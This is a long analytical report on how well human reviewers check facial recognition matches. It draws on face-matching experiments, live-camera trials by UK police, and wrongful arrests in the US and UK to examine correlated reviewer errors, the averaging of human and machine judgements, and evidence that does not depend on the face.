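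A single reviewer could also accept fewer false matches by being stricter. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a volunteer strict enough to accept only 4.4% of these false matches would accept about 32% of the true ones. Two independent reviewers do clearly better, accepting 45% of true matches at the same false-match rate. If the reviewers' judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the pair accepts 56% of true matches, while one reviewer strict enough to accept the same share of false matches (12.7%) would accept 54%. The agency would then be paying for a second person and gaining little more than it could by telling the first to be stricter.

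Requiring two acceptances out of three improves both figures, though correlated errors would shrink this benefit too. The agency would need the third person only when the first two disagreed. Independent reviewers would disagree on 33% of these false matches and 44% of the true ones. That is a lot of extra work, but the pairs in the experiment were hard, and ordinary cases should produce fewer disagreements.

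London's policy suggests asking a colleague only to operators who are inclined to reject a match. This may save some true matches that would otherwise be rejected, but matches the operator accepts get no second check at that stage. By contrast, the EU rule requires a second check only for matches that the first operator accepts.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer can make the same mistake as the first, because both see the same shadows, turned head and resemblance in the pictures. *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013) found that people consistently rated some pairs of different people as more alike than some pairs showing the same person. Adding reviewers doesn't help with such pairs, because most reviewers will get them wrong.

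The software's verdict can also mislead both reviewers at once. By the higher of the earlier estimates, each reviewer would accept 40% of the closest false matches if the software labelled them "same". If the reviewers' answers correlated at 0.5, both would accept 28% of these matches, so two reviewers who had seen the verdict would be a weaker check than one who hadn't.

The second reviewer may also follow the first, because a colleague's answer can sway people as much as a computer's. In the Mayfield case, the official verifier knew the first fingerprint examiner's conclusion and repeated the mistake. A second reviewer who receives only the matches a colleague has accepted knows the colleague's answer without being told. An agency that wants to hide that answer has to send some of the rejected matches too, much as the FBI laboratory did with fingerprints.

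It is hard to find out how strongly reviewers' errors correlate in practice. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked 113 people to judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged about 0.54, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 between one person's repeated ratings. But these figures combine pairs showing the same person with pairs showing different people. Two people who are usually right will agree for that reason alone, so their ratings can correlate even if they rarely make the same mistake.

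How often people changed their minds is a better guide. On 36% of the pairs showing different people, participants did not give the same answer all three times. Combined with their error rates, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between one person's repeated answers on these pairs. Two people should agree less than one person does on a second look, so a correlation of 0.5 is probably too pessimistic for reviewers who work separately on pictures like these. It is more plausible for a reviewer who knows a colleague's answer. For the fingerprint examiners in the FBI's first test, who worked separately, the estimated rate at which two of them would make the same wrong exclusion implies a correlation of only about 0.04.

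An agency could use its logs to check for copying between reviewers. If they almost never disagree, either the cases are very easy or one reviewer is following the other. Slipping in a few matches the agency knows are false would help it tell which.

### Votes, ratings and discussion

White and colleagues also tested group decisions by randomly grouping 300 people's answers to 168 pairs of good photographs and counting each group's answers as votes. Individuals averaged 89.9%, while groups of 32 were right on 99.2% of pairs. Voting also helped the 47 people who had scored below 83%, whose answers in groups of eight averaged 85.4%, higher than any of them scored alone.

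However, pairs did worse than individuals. The researchers counted a split vote as "same", so a pair accepted the match whenever either person did. This is the "either of two" rule from the table, and an agency that wants to catch false matches should avoid it.

Ratings handle disagreements better than votes do. If one reviewer rates a pair 1 ("sure different") on a seven-point scale and the other rates it 5 (a hesitant "same"), the average is 3, which leans towards "different". When 30 students used a seven-point scale, averaging two people's ratings raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.907 to 0.949. The gains levelled off at about eight to ten people.

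The wording of the question mattered as well. In another experiment on harder pairs, individuals who rated how likely the pictures were to show the same person had an AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.724 for those who rated how similar the pictures were. Using two reviewers instead of one raised the AUC for similarity ratings only to 0.778. Changing the question therefore helped more than adding a reviewer, and it costs almost nothing.

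A group can be more accurate overall without catching many more false matches. The table shows the results from Carragher and Hancock's first experiment when they averaged ratings and treated any average above the midpoint of the scale as "same".

| Ratings averaged | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person, first attempt | 21.3% | 85.0% |
| One person, three attempts | 24.2% | 92.2% |
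| Two people | 20.0% | 89.9% |
| Three people | 18.3% | 95.2% |

Most of the improvement was on true matches, partly because people became more willing to answer "same" as the session went on. By the third round, individuals were accepting 30.5% of false matches, and the groups included answers from later rounds. In a second experiment with about a week between rounds, this drift was smaller, and averaging three people cut the false matches accepted from 22.7% to 15.2%. To accept even fewer, an agency can require a higher average before it treats a pair as a match, an adjustment it can't make with simple yes-or-no answers.

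The members of these groups never met, and their answers were combined only in calculations. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching* (Dowsett and Burton, 2015), two students sat at one screen, discussed each pair of faces and agreed on an answer. Students working together did better than students working alone and those who gave their answers to an experimenter in the room, so company alone doesn't explain the gain. On an easy test, they were no better than their stronger member had been alone, within the margin of error. On a harder test, 18 pairs of students scored 86.7%, while their stronger members had averaged 80.6% in an earlier round. The real advantage may be larger, because some people were probably the stronger member only through luck in that round.

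Dowsett and Burton give only overall accuracy for the pairs, so it is unclear how much better the pairs became at rejecting false matches. They also point out that people in groups sometimes conform by giving answers they don't believe. A constable may find it harder to contradict a sergeant than a student would to contradict another student.

Reviewers may not need to discuss a case. Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) compared pairs who worked together with pairs whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. The pairs who worked together had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.86 for individuals, but were no more accurate than the pairs who worked separately. Keeping reviewers apart should therefore sacrifice little accuracy. It also prevents one from deferring to the other and leaves a record of what each thought.

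With three or more reviewers, a simple vote can also work well. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared ways of combining answers in three face-matching tests and found that following the majority was best in all three.

### Choosing the team as well as averaging it

Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, tested both selection and averaging on a version of the Australian passport task. The 114 students each worked through 80 lists, comparing an applicant with four faces chosen by the passport office's software. The students had taken other face tests a week earlier, so the researchers could work out what an agency would gain by choosing the best scorers.

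Choosing students at least one standard deviation above the average raised accuracy on the lists from 70.5% to 77.9%. This 7.4-point gain is close to the 8 points that the selection formula gave earlier for a partly invented example. Selection also reduced false matches. The chosen students wrongly picked someone on 13.1% of lists, compared with 20.8% for everyone.

Averaging the ratings of three unselected students raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.941. With three selected students, it reached 0.963. An agency can therefore benefit from both selecting reviewers and averaging their ratings, but exceptional reviewers will take longer to find than ordinary ones.

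Some teams did consistently better than their members' individual scores predicted. This advantage disappeared when Balsdon and colleagues used a measure that isn't affected by response bias. They think the successful teams probably balanced people who lean towards "match" with people who lean the other way, rather than combining different ways of comparing faces, as they had first considered. Two reviewers who both lean towards "match", as super-recognisers tend to, would not correct each other like this.

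### How to average a person with a machine

The second reviewer can also be software. In the 2018 comparison of examiners, super-recognisers and students, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave perfect accuracy, according to David White, one of the researchers. But that test had only 20 pairs of faces, so the combination could still make errors on others.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when such averaging helps. They used ratings of 84 pairs of photographs by 73 people, including 27 facial examiners and 32 students. Each person had rated every pair from 1 ("sure they are the same person") to 5 ("sure they are different people"). An algorithm published in 2015 measured the distance between the templates of the two photographs in each pair, which is larger when the faces look less alike.

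The two scales differ, so the researchers first converted each distance, s, to the range of the human ratings, h:

converted score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Suppose the distances run from 20 to 120 (invented figures). A distance of 45 is a quarter of the way along, so it becomes 2 on the five-point scale, a fairly confident "same". If the reviewer answers 5, the average is 3.5, slightly on the side of "different". The researchers did this for all 84 pairs, then compared the AUC of the averaged ratings with that of the better partner alone.

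The further apart the partners were in accuracy, the less they gained from averaging their judgements, whether they were two people or a person and a machine. The machine alone had an AUC of 0.947. The best limit for combining judgements was an AUC gap of 0.092, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 or more could improve on the machine's results despite being considerably less accurate. Most people below that level made the machine's results worse.

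When the researchers paired everyone with the machine, the mean AUC was 0.962, but 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) did worse than the machine alone (0.947), and the worst fell to 0.874. When they averaged the human and machine scores only for people within the limit and used the machine's score for the rest, the mean AUC rose slightly, to 0.969. The larger benefit was that the weakest reviewers no longer pulled any result below the machine's own AUC.

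A simple model explains why the gap matters. If two partners make independent errors and their ratings vary equally, averaging gives a sensitivity (d′) of

d′ of the average = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2

Two partners who each have a d′ of 2 reach 2.83 together. Partners with d′ values of 2 and 1 reach 2.12, a small gain over the stronger partner alone. With values of 2 and 0.5, they reach only 1.77, so the stronger partner would do better alone. The weaker partner helps only if their d′ is at least 41% of the stronger partner's, and this minimum is higher if the two partners' errors overlap.

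The damage comes from giving both partners equal weight. If each partner were weighted by accuracy, the pair with 2 and 0.5 would reach 2.06. Likelihood ratios have the same advantage when software combines a strong biometric with a weak one. But the agency would have to know each reviewer's accuracy, and the gain from such a weak partner would hardly justify the effort.

An agency can't simply adopt the limit of 0.092, because Phillips and colleagues chose it to give the best results for these people, and it may do less well with others. On their second test, which used the 184 people and 20 pairs from the 2018 comparison, the best limit was 0.188, about twice as large. In that test, pairing everyone with the machine gave a mean AUC of 0.944, worse than the 0.958 the machine achieved alone, while selective pairing gave 0.975.

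Both algorithms are also old. Suppose a current one had an invented but plausible AUC of 0.999 on the second test's pairs. Under the model, a reviewer would need an AUC of about 0.90 to improve on it, even if the two made independent errors. Facial examiners were the only group in the 2018 comparison with a median above that. As algorithms improve, fewer people will be accurate enough to add anything by looking at the same two photographs.

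An agency can also do without the machine if it pairs its reviewers carefully. On the first test, the best possible human pairs did about as well as selective pairing with the machine. They did worse on the second because every weak reviewer had to be paired with someone, whereas the machine could replace a weak reviewer altogether.

### Who should have the last word?

Police and border agencies normally let the reviewer reject any match the software proposes. This veto works like the rule that requires two biometrics to match, because the score must pass the threshold and the reviewer must accept. It shares that rule's weakness of ignoring how strong each judgement was. A reviewer's slight doubt cancels an extremely high score as completely as certainty that the match is wrong. If the two judgements were averaged, the high score would outweigh the slight doubt.

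But averaging can also override a reviewer who is right. If the reviewer thinks the faces show different people but the machine's score is high enough, the average still indicates a match, and police might stop someone their own reviewer had ruled out.

The argument for the veto is mainly about accountability. An officer, unlike an average, can give reasons for a decision, answer questions about it in court and face discipline for carelessness. An officer may also know something that isn't in the photographs, such as that the suspect was in prison on the day of the burglary. Article 14 of the AI Act supports the veto too, because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

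The argument against a human veto is that people often use it badly. Phillips and colleagues note that people sometimes override correct machine decisions even when they know the machine is generally more accurate. That is partly why people who saw the simulated machine's answers did worse than the machine alone. Accountability can also be an illusion if an officer takes the blame for an error most people couldn't have spotted.

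Supporters of the veto can answer that such comparisons count both errors equally, although a wrongful arrest may do far more harm than a lost lead. Even a poor reviewer with a veto can't add false matches to those the software proposed. The tests of averaging also used a mixture of true and false matches with a wide range of scores. Police reviewers mostly see pairs that the software has scored as very similar, so the score may be much less useful for identifying the wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues didn't test averaging on the results of a large database search.

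Those who favour averaging reply that an agency can hold responsible the official who chooses the weights and the cut-off, and can measure the method's error rate before using it. The agency can measure a reviewer's error rate only by testing the reviewer regularly. A court or an arresting officer may also put too much trust in a check by a reviewer who accepts a fifth of the closest false matches.

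The accuracy argument is stronger for comparing the photographs and the accountability argument for deciding whether to act, so an agency could treat these as separate decisions. Two reviewers would rate the faces without seeing the score or each other's answers, and the software would average its score with the ratings of any reviewer accurate enough to improve the result. If the average was high enough, the match would go to an officer, who could still refuse to act on it. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement. Under Article 14(5), both reviewers would presumably still have to confirm the match, so the average could rule out a match they had both accepted but couldn't override a rejection by either of them.

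## How well does human review work when live cameras raise an alert?

Officers who review a live alert have to decide whether to stop someone who is already walking away. Researchers observed London police doing this in 2018 and 2019, and most of the people officers stopped after an alert had been misidentified. Current systems raise far fewer false alerts, so wrongful stops are now rare. But that improvement happens before an officer reviews the alert, and it is hard to tell from the published counts how well officers catch the remaining errors.

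### From the alert to the identity check

Suppose a woman walks past a police camera and her face scores above the threshold against a photograph on the watchlist. The operator's screen shows an alert with both images. If the operator thinks the match is credible, officers in the street receive her description by radio or the images on a handheld device. They find her and ask her name. They can then look at an identity document or scan her fingerprints, and check whether she is still wanted.

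| Step | Errors it can catch | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator compares the images | False matches, especially obvious ones such as the wrong sex | Often a few seconds |
| Officer looks at the person | False matches that are clearer in the flesh | Until the person disappears |
| Questions and identity check | Almost any mistaken identity | Minutes, but the stop has already happened |
| Check of police records | Correct matches to people who are no longer wanted | Minutes |

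How long the operator has to review an alert depends largely on where the officers stand. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes trials at a shopping centre in Stratford where officers waited under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so anyone who triggered an alert walked past them within seconds. At a normal walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a person reaches officers 10 metres beyond the camera in about 7 seconds and officers 40 metres beyond it in nearly 30. The longer distance gives the operator more time to think, but it also makes the person easier to lose.

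Slow equipment can use up all of this time. In Cardiff, an alert once reached the operator 90 seconds after the software found the match (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018, *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*).

The officers in the street also need to know whom to look for. A camera that zooms in far enough to recognise a face shows little of the person's clothing. Just before Christmas, one London operator could only tell colleagues in a crowded Leicester Square to look for a blond man in his twenties. On the coldest day of that winter, another team searched for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. Handheld devices that showed the images would have helped, but they often didn't work.

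### What researchers saw in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten live trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, in the control room and on the street. The system used an older version of NEC's NeoFace with a threshold of 0.55 and watchlists of about 300 to 2,400 people. It raised 42 alerts that officers could act on.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
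| Officers accepted it but lost the person | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

A news report, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), described the system as 81% inaccurate, and the force attacked the findings. The 81% figure goes further than the evidence because it counts as errors the 16 matches that officers rejected and the four people they lost, although nobody checked who those people were. Fussey and Murray concluded only that eight of the 42 matches were verifiably correct.

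Officers caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. The share would be lower if any of the 16 matches they rejected were correct, or if any of the four people they lost were false matches. Untrained volunteers in the US Department of Homeland Security's experiment rejected 79% of even the closest false matches, but they had good photographs and no time limit.

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene" in the trials they observed. Officers didn't reject any alerts until midway through the third trial. By then they had acted on five alerts in Stratford, all of which were wrong. In the last trial, the officers in the control van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match. Under this policy, only one of two reviewers has to accept a match, which lets through more false matches than one reviewer working alone.

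Some operators tried to save time by radioing a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether to accept the match. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators went on to reject the match. Asking officers only to keep the person in sight would have saved as much time, but officers needed to be able to tell this request from an instruction to stop the person.

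The handheld devices led to more stops, although they were meant to provide a second check by letting an officer in the street compare the watchlist image with the actual person. Officers with the devices never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often stopped people when the control room had rejected the match or was still discussing it. The devices also showed them possible matches that scored below the threshold.

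At least five times in the last trial, these officers made the decision to stop someone. They were right twice and wrong three times. One of the people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, whom five plain-clothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street. The control room judged that match not credible, but only after the stop.

However, acting early sometimes caught the right person. Colleagues stopped two of the eight correctly matched people even though officers in the van had rejected one match and were leaning towards rejecting the other because of an apparent age difference. Waiting for the control room would have spared some innocent people from being stopped, but it might also have lost these two correct matches.

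Officers' expectations may have contributed to the presumption. They were told at briefings that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but an officer at one briefing called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Long periods of inactivity may also have contributed. During one ten-hour trial, the system raised a single alert, which led officers to stop the wrong person.

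Two of the eight correct matches involved out-of-date watchlist entries. In one case, police no longer wanted the man. In the other, the person said that the listed offence had already been dealt with, and officers arrested them for a lesser one. Operators can't catch this kind of error by comparing faces.

### What happened in South Wales

South Wales Police had many more alerts to review, 2,632 over four days around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Operators judged 78 of them (3%) correct. Many of the watchlist photographs were poor, and the operators became bored and frustrated. The force later raised the threshold, chose better photographs and installed a new algorithm.

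At three Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, the system raised 48 alerts, excluding those for police staff helping to test it. Operators judged 22 correct and 22 false, and their decisions on the other four are missing. Of the 22 they judged correct, five led to an arrest and seven led to the wrong person being stopped. The outcomes of the rest were unclear or unrecorded.

Seven of the 12 accepted matches with a known outcome were wrong. Yet Davies and colleagues count all 22 accepted matches as true positives, because they define a true positive as a match that the operator judged correct. By that definition, the share of true positives rose from 3% at the Champions League final to 46% at the rugby. The improvement was probably real, but the 46% reflects operators' judgements, and officers in the street found several of those to be mistaken.

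The South Wales operators may still have done better than the London ones. If all 22 of their rejections were right, they caught 22 of at least 29 false alerts, or up to 76%. They also had some practice with particular faces, since one woman's watchlist photograph produced ten false alerts across the autumn and Six Nations matches. An operator who recognised the photograph could reject those alerts quickly, but might also reject a correct alert if she did walk past, so replacing the photograph would be safer.

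Two operators in a van didn't always make separate judgements. Sometimes one of them made most of the decisions, and civilian staff often deferred to police officers. Operators were also more likely to accept matches with higher scores, perhaps because the faces looked more alike or because the score influenced their decisions. The evaluation can't separate these two explanations.

The accuracy figures from both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because police have better software and usually better watchlist photographs. But reviewers still work under time pressure, and finding someone in a crowd is still difficult.

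### How many false alerts do cameras raise now?

Live facial recognition deployments in London led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers spoke briefly to six of them, didn't stop the other four, and arrested none, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

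From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, mounting them on lamp posts and other street furniture and monitoring them remotely. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports 173 arrests over 24 operations and one false alert, which led to a brief stop.

Greater Manchester Police publishes figures for each deployment in its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The table includes five consecutive deployments from 19 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 and the trial on London's railways. The railway trial cost about £320,000, according to Liang.

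| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts that led to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 6 |
| Croydon, 2025–26 | Over 470,000 | – | 1 | 1 |
| London railways | Over 500,000 | – | 1 | – |
| Greater Manchester, five deployments | 85,831 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The Manchester row shows 42 alerts, the same number as in the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed. Officers confirmed eight of the alerts in London and 41 in Manchester, where they recorded the other as true but unconfirmed.

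London's figures suggest that the software did more than the officers to prevent mistaken stops. Only four of the ten people it wrongly flagged in 2024–25 avoided a stop, so officers caught at most 40% of the false alerts. They may have caught fewer, because some of the four may have walked away before anyone reached them. If officers had the 79% success rate of the volunteers in the American experiment, they would have had less than a 1% chance of catching four or fewer out of ten.

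The false matches that pass a strict threshold are the hardest to reject, and officers get very little practice at rejecting them, so the officers aren't necessarily careless. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* implies that the Croydon cameras ran for about 100 hours, during which the operators saw one false alert. Anyone who accepted every alert in London in 2024–25 would have been right 99.5% of the time.

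Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the result is depends on the share of people walking past the cameras who were Black. If that share was 40% and false alerts fell on people at random, eight or more out of ten would happen about once in 80 times. The result would be unremarkable only if the share were close to half. The force may have used a different test, and repeated false alerts for the same person would weaken this one, but a small sample doesn't by itself make the imbalance insignificant.

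### Why rejected alerts and missed people are hard to count

To measure how well operators review alerts, a police force would have to record the operator's decision on each alert and later establish who the person was. Police rarely publish those decisions and usually can't establish the person's identity. Greater Manchester's register divides alerts into true and false, and each of those into confirmed and unconfirmed, but has no column for alerts the operator rejected. A rejected alert would presumably appear as an unconfirmed false one, even if the operator was wrong to reject it.

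Poor record-keeping makes this worse. In South Wales, operators' decisions were missing or unclear for about a quarter of alerts, with both the old and new algorithms. Some operators explained their reasoning in detail, while others wrote nothing. New logbooks designed for the task helped, but they still had gaps.

When the system misses a wanted man, for example because he walks past with his head down, it leaves no record and raises no alert for anyone to review, so police don't know that he was there. In Leicester Square, the software matched the blond man only after he had crossed the camera's whole field of view. If he had left a moment earlier, the system would have missed him too.

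In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, NeoFace recognised volunteers on 85% of their walks at its default threshold. If London's cameras did equally well in 2024–25, their 2,067 true alerts would imply about 365 misses. The real number could be quite different, since it depends on the threshold, the crowds and the quality of the watchlist photographs. A Blue Watchlist test can measure misses at a particular site, but South Wales Police's records of such tests became so unreliable that the evaluation left most of them out.

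Essex Police paused its live deployments after a University of Cambridge study found that its system was more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people on it from other groups. The system raises no alert when it misses someone, so operators reviewing alerts could not have noticed or corrected this difference.

### When the identity check doesn't end the stop

An identity check can clear an innocent person quickly only if officers believe its result. In 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to someone on the watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner. In this account, which is Thompson's side of the story, the presumption to intervene continued after the stop, and the officers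 apparently trusted the match more than his documents.

Wanted people sometimes carry false papers, so officers can have good reason to ask for more proof of identity, such as a fingerprint scan. But in the earlier trials at Romford, in east London, officers could arrest people who refused a scan and take them to a police station for further checks. A false match could therefore lead to an arrest without any officer deciding that the faces matched beyond doubt.

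Thompson challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in the High Court and lost. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that it was acting lawfully. The same statement reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year, a period that probably overlaps with the one in the annual report. The ruling that the force may use the cameras is not evidence that its officers review alerts well. A force could reduce the harm from cases like Thompson's by limiting how long these stops last and telling officers which documents are enough to end one.

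### Shops and the wrong customer

Shop staff who review alerts have fewer powers and less information than police. They can't search police records or scan a customer's fingerprints, and a customer they wrongly accuse may have no easy way to prove their identity.

In 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket approached the wrong man after the system alerted them to someone else. They made the mistake while looking for that person among the customers. The software hadn't matched the man they approached to anyone, so no threshold could have prevented the mistake. A second reviewer in a back office wouldn't have prevented it either, because the two images in the alert might well have shown the same person. Police can make the same mistake when they search a crowd for someone in a black coat with a fur hood. The obvious safeguard is for whoever approaches the customer to carry the camera image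 and compare it with the customer before speaking.

A 2024 trial in New Zealand supermarkets provides a rare count of the alerts that reviewers didn't accept. Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery company, tried live facial recognition in 25 stores, and the country's Privacy Commissioner examined the trial. Two trained staff members had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. The company also raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% on its system's scale.

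The cameras scanned about 226 million faces, including many repeat scans of regular shoppers, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches and did not confirm the other 534 (31%). That is a much larger share than London's officers could have rejected, which suggests that the staff weren't just accepting whatever the system proposed. It doesn't show that their decisions were right, because nobody independently checked the identity of everyone they accepted or turned down.

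The two-person rule also depended on staff following it under pressure. Staff at a Rotorua store confronted a woman they had mistaken for someone banned from the shop, and the company blamed human error.

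## Why has human review failed to prevent wrongful arrests?

An identity check can usually end a mistaken stop after a live alert, but after a retrospective search it only confirms that police have found the person in the custody photograph. In the best-documented wrongful arrests, someone compared the faces before the arrest and agreed with the software. Police then treated this agreement as further evidence and didn't check facts unrelated to the face, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

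### Robert Williams and the witness who hadn't seen the theft

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. An image examiner with the Michigan State Police searched a still from the shop's video against a database that included driving licence photographs. The results included an old picture of Robert Williams. The examiner's report to Detroit police carried a prominent warning that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the standard US police must meet to make an arrest.

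A detective put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed the line-up to an investigator from the shop's security contractor. She picked Williams, but she had only seen the theft on video, so she was in effect a third reviewer comparing the same footage with the same photograph. Police used her choice to obtain a warrant.

Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and detained him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held the still beside his face to show it wasn't him. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Williams eventually worked out that he had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft. Police hadn't asked him for an alibi before the arrest, which came 15 months after the theft, when few people could say where they had been on an ordinary afternoon.

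### Suspects hundreds of miles away

In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to steal money from banks. Face recognition software suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance images with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and decided that her features, build and hair matched, although hair is a poor guide to identity.

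Officers arrested Lipps in July, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before she was taken to North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, but Fargo police didn't interview her until she had been in custody for about five months. They released her after nearly six months in jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The error took longer to correct because Lipps was arrested in another state. A court deciding whether to extradite a suspect generally checks that officers have the person named in the warrant, as they did with Lipps, and leaves the question of guilt to the state that issued the warrant.

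Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that a facial recognition match was the key evidence police used against this alibi. But if Dillon was telling the truth, he only looked like the suspect, and large searches produce that kind of false match. Police needed to check the alibi before they could know how much weight to give the match.

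Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. The complaint accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation", but the court has not yet ruled on that allegation. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, similarly attributes the area's wrongful arrests to police who treated candidate matches as probable cause instead of leads.

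### The arrest that police defended as a human decision

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They had compared CCTV footage of the burglar with the national database, as Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am.

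Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. Choudhury has a beard, and the only resemblance he could see was the curly hair. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he wasn't the suspect once they had compared the pictures. If so, human review caught the error, but only after he was in custody.

The force apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had relied on their "own visual assessment" after the match. It had also told him that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest. Both statements can be true, because the officers did make a judgement, but they were looking at Choudhury's face only because software had picked it from about 19 million images for its similarity to the burglar's. Their agreement with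 the match was therefore much weaker evidence than if they had come across him in some other way.

His home address should also have raised doubts. Milton Keynes has less than 1% of the UK's population, so anyone a national search falsely matches will nearly always live elsewhere. Most burglars, however, offend fairly close to home. A suspect who lived 100 miles away and had no known link to the city was therefore more likely to be a lookalike than a local suspect with an equally similar face would have been.

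Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and released him without further action. They now have a second photograph of him, which future searches could also wrongly match.

### How one resemblance becomes several pieces of evidence

Each further piece of evidence should multiply the odds that police have the right person by its likelihood ratio:

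new odds = old odds × P(evidence | right person) / P(evidence | wrong person)

When the software has chosen a lookalike, a human reviewer is also quite likely to accept the wrong person. In an experiment by the US Department of Homeland Security, volunteers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of the closest false ones, so they were only about three times as likely to accept a true match as a close false one. A second reviewer's agreement adds even less evidence, because both reviewers see the same resemblance.

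The same problem affects a photo line-up, even when the witness saw the crime. Police are meant to place the suspect among people who fit the same general description, so that a witness who can't remember the culprit has no reason to pick the suspect over the others. But a suspect chosen by software may look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness with a good memory may then be more likely to pick the wrong person than a witness who remembers little.

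In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students picked the innocent lookalike 8% of the time with the smallest gallery and 20% with the largest.

The table combines these figures in an example. It assumes that the top candidate has a 20% chance of being the culprit before anyone looks at the result, and that a witness picks the culprit half the time when he is in the line-up. Both numbers are invented. The middle column treats the judgements as independent and uses the 8% figure for the witness. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers and uses the 20% figure.

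| Evidence so far | Chance of guilt if judgements are independent | Chance of guilt allowing for the resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Search result | 20% | 20% |
| Operator accepts the match | 44% | 44% |
| Investigator also accepts it | 72% | 52% |
| Witness picks the suspect | 94% | 73% |

An investigator who treats the judgements as independent would put the risk of arresting the wrong person at about 6%, when it is about 27%. Even that is probably too low, because a lookalike who fools two reviewers is more likely than other lookalikes to fool the witness.

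Asking the witness again doesn't solve the problem, since people who have picked a photograph tend to pick the same person later, partly because they remember the photograph. A confident identification in court may therefore repeat the error from the line-up.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition search in an indecent exposure investigation. The woman who reported the incident also picked him from a photo line-up, but he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police were looking for was about 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in jail, and the charges were dropped in July after phone data suggested he had been elsewhere, as Particle.news reports in *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful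 Arrest*.

Height is useful because the software didn't select him for it. The heights of American men have a standard deviation of about three inches, so two randomly chosen men differ by more than two inches roughly 60% of the time. A reliable estimate of the culprit's height could therefore clear more than half of the men whom a search wrongly matches, even if their faces are almost identical to the culprit's. (Witnesses and cameras often give only rough estimates, but a difference of eight inches is hard to explain that way.)

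Phone locations, bank records and work calendars can clear even more people, but police don't always have them before an arrest. Officers may need legal authority to obtain records, and asking a guilty suspect for an alibi gives that person time to run or destroy evidence. These are good reasons to act quickly in a dangerous case. They are weaker in Robert Williams's case, where the theft was more than a year old, and they don't apply to height or apparent age, which an officer can often check without contacting anyone.

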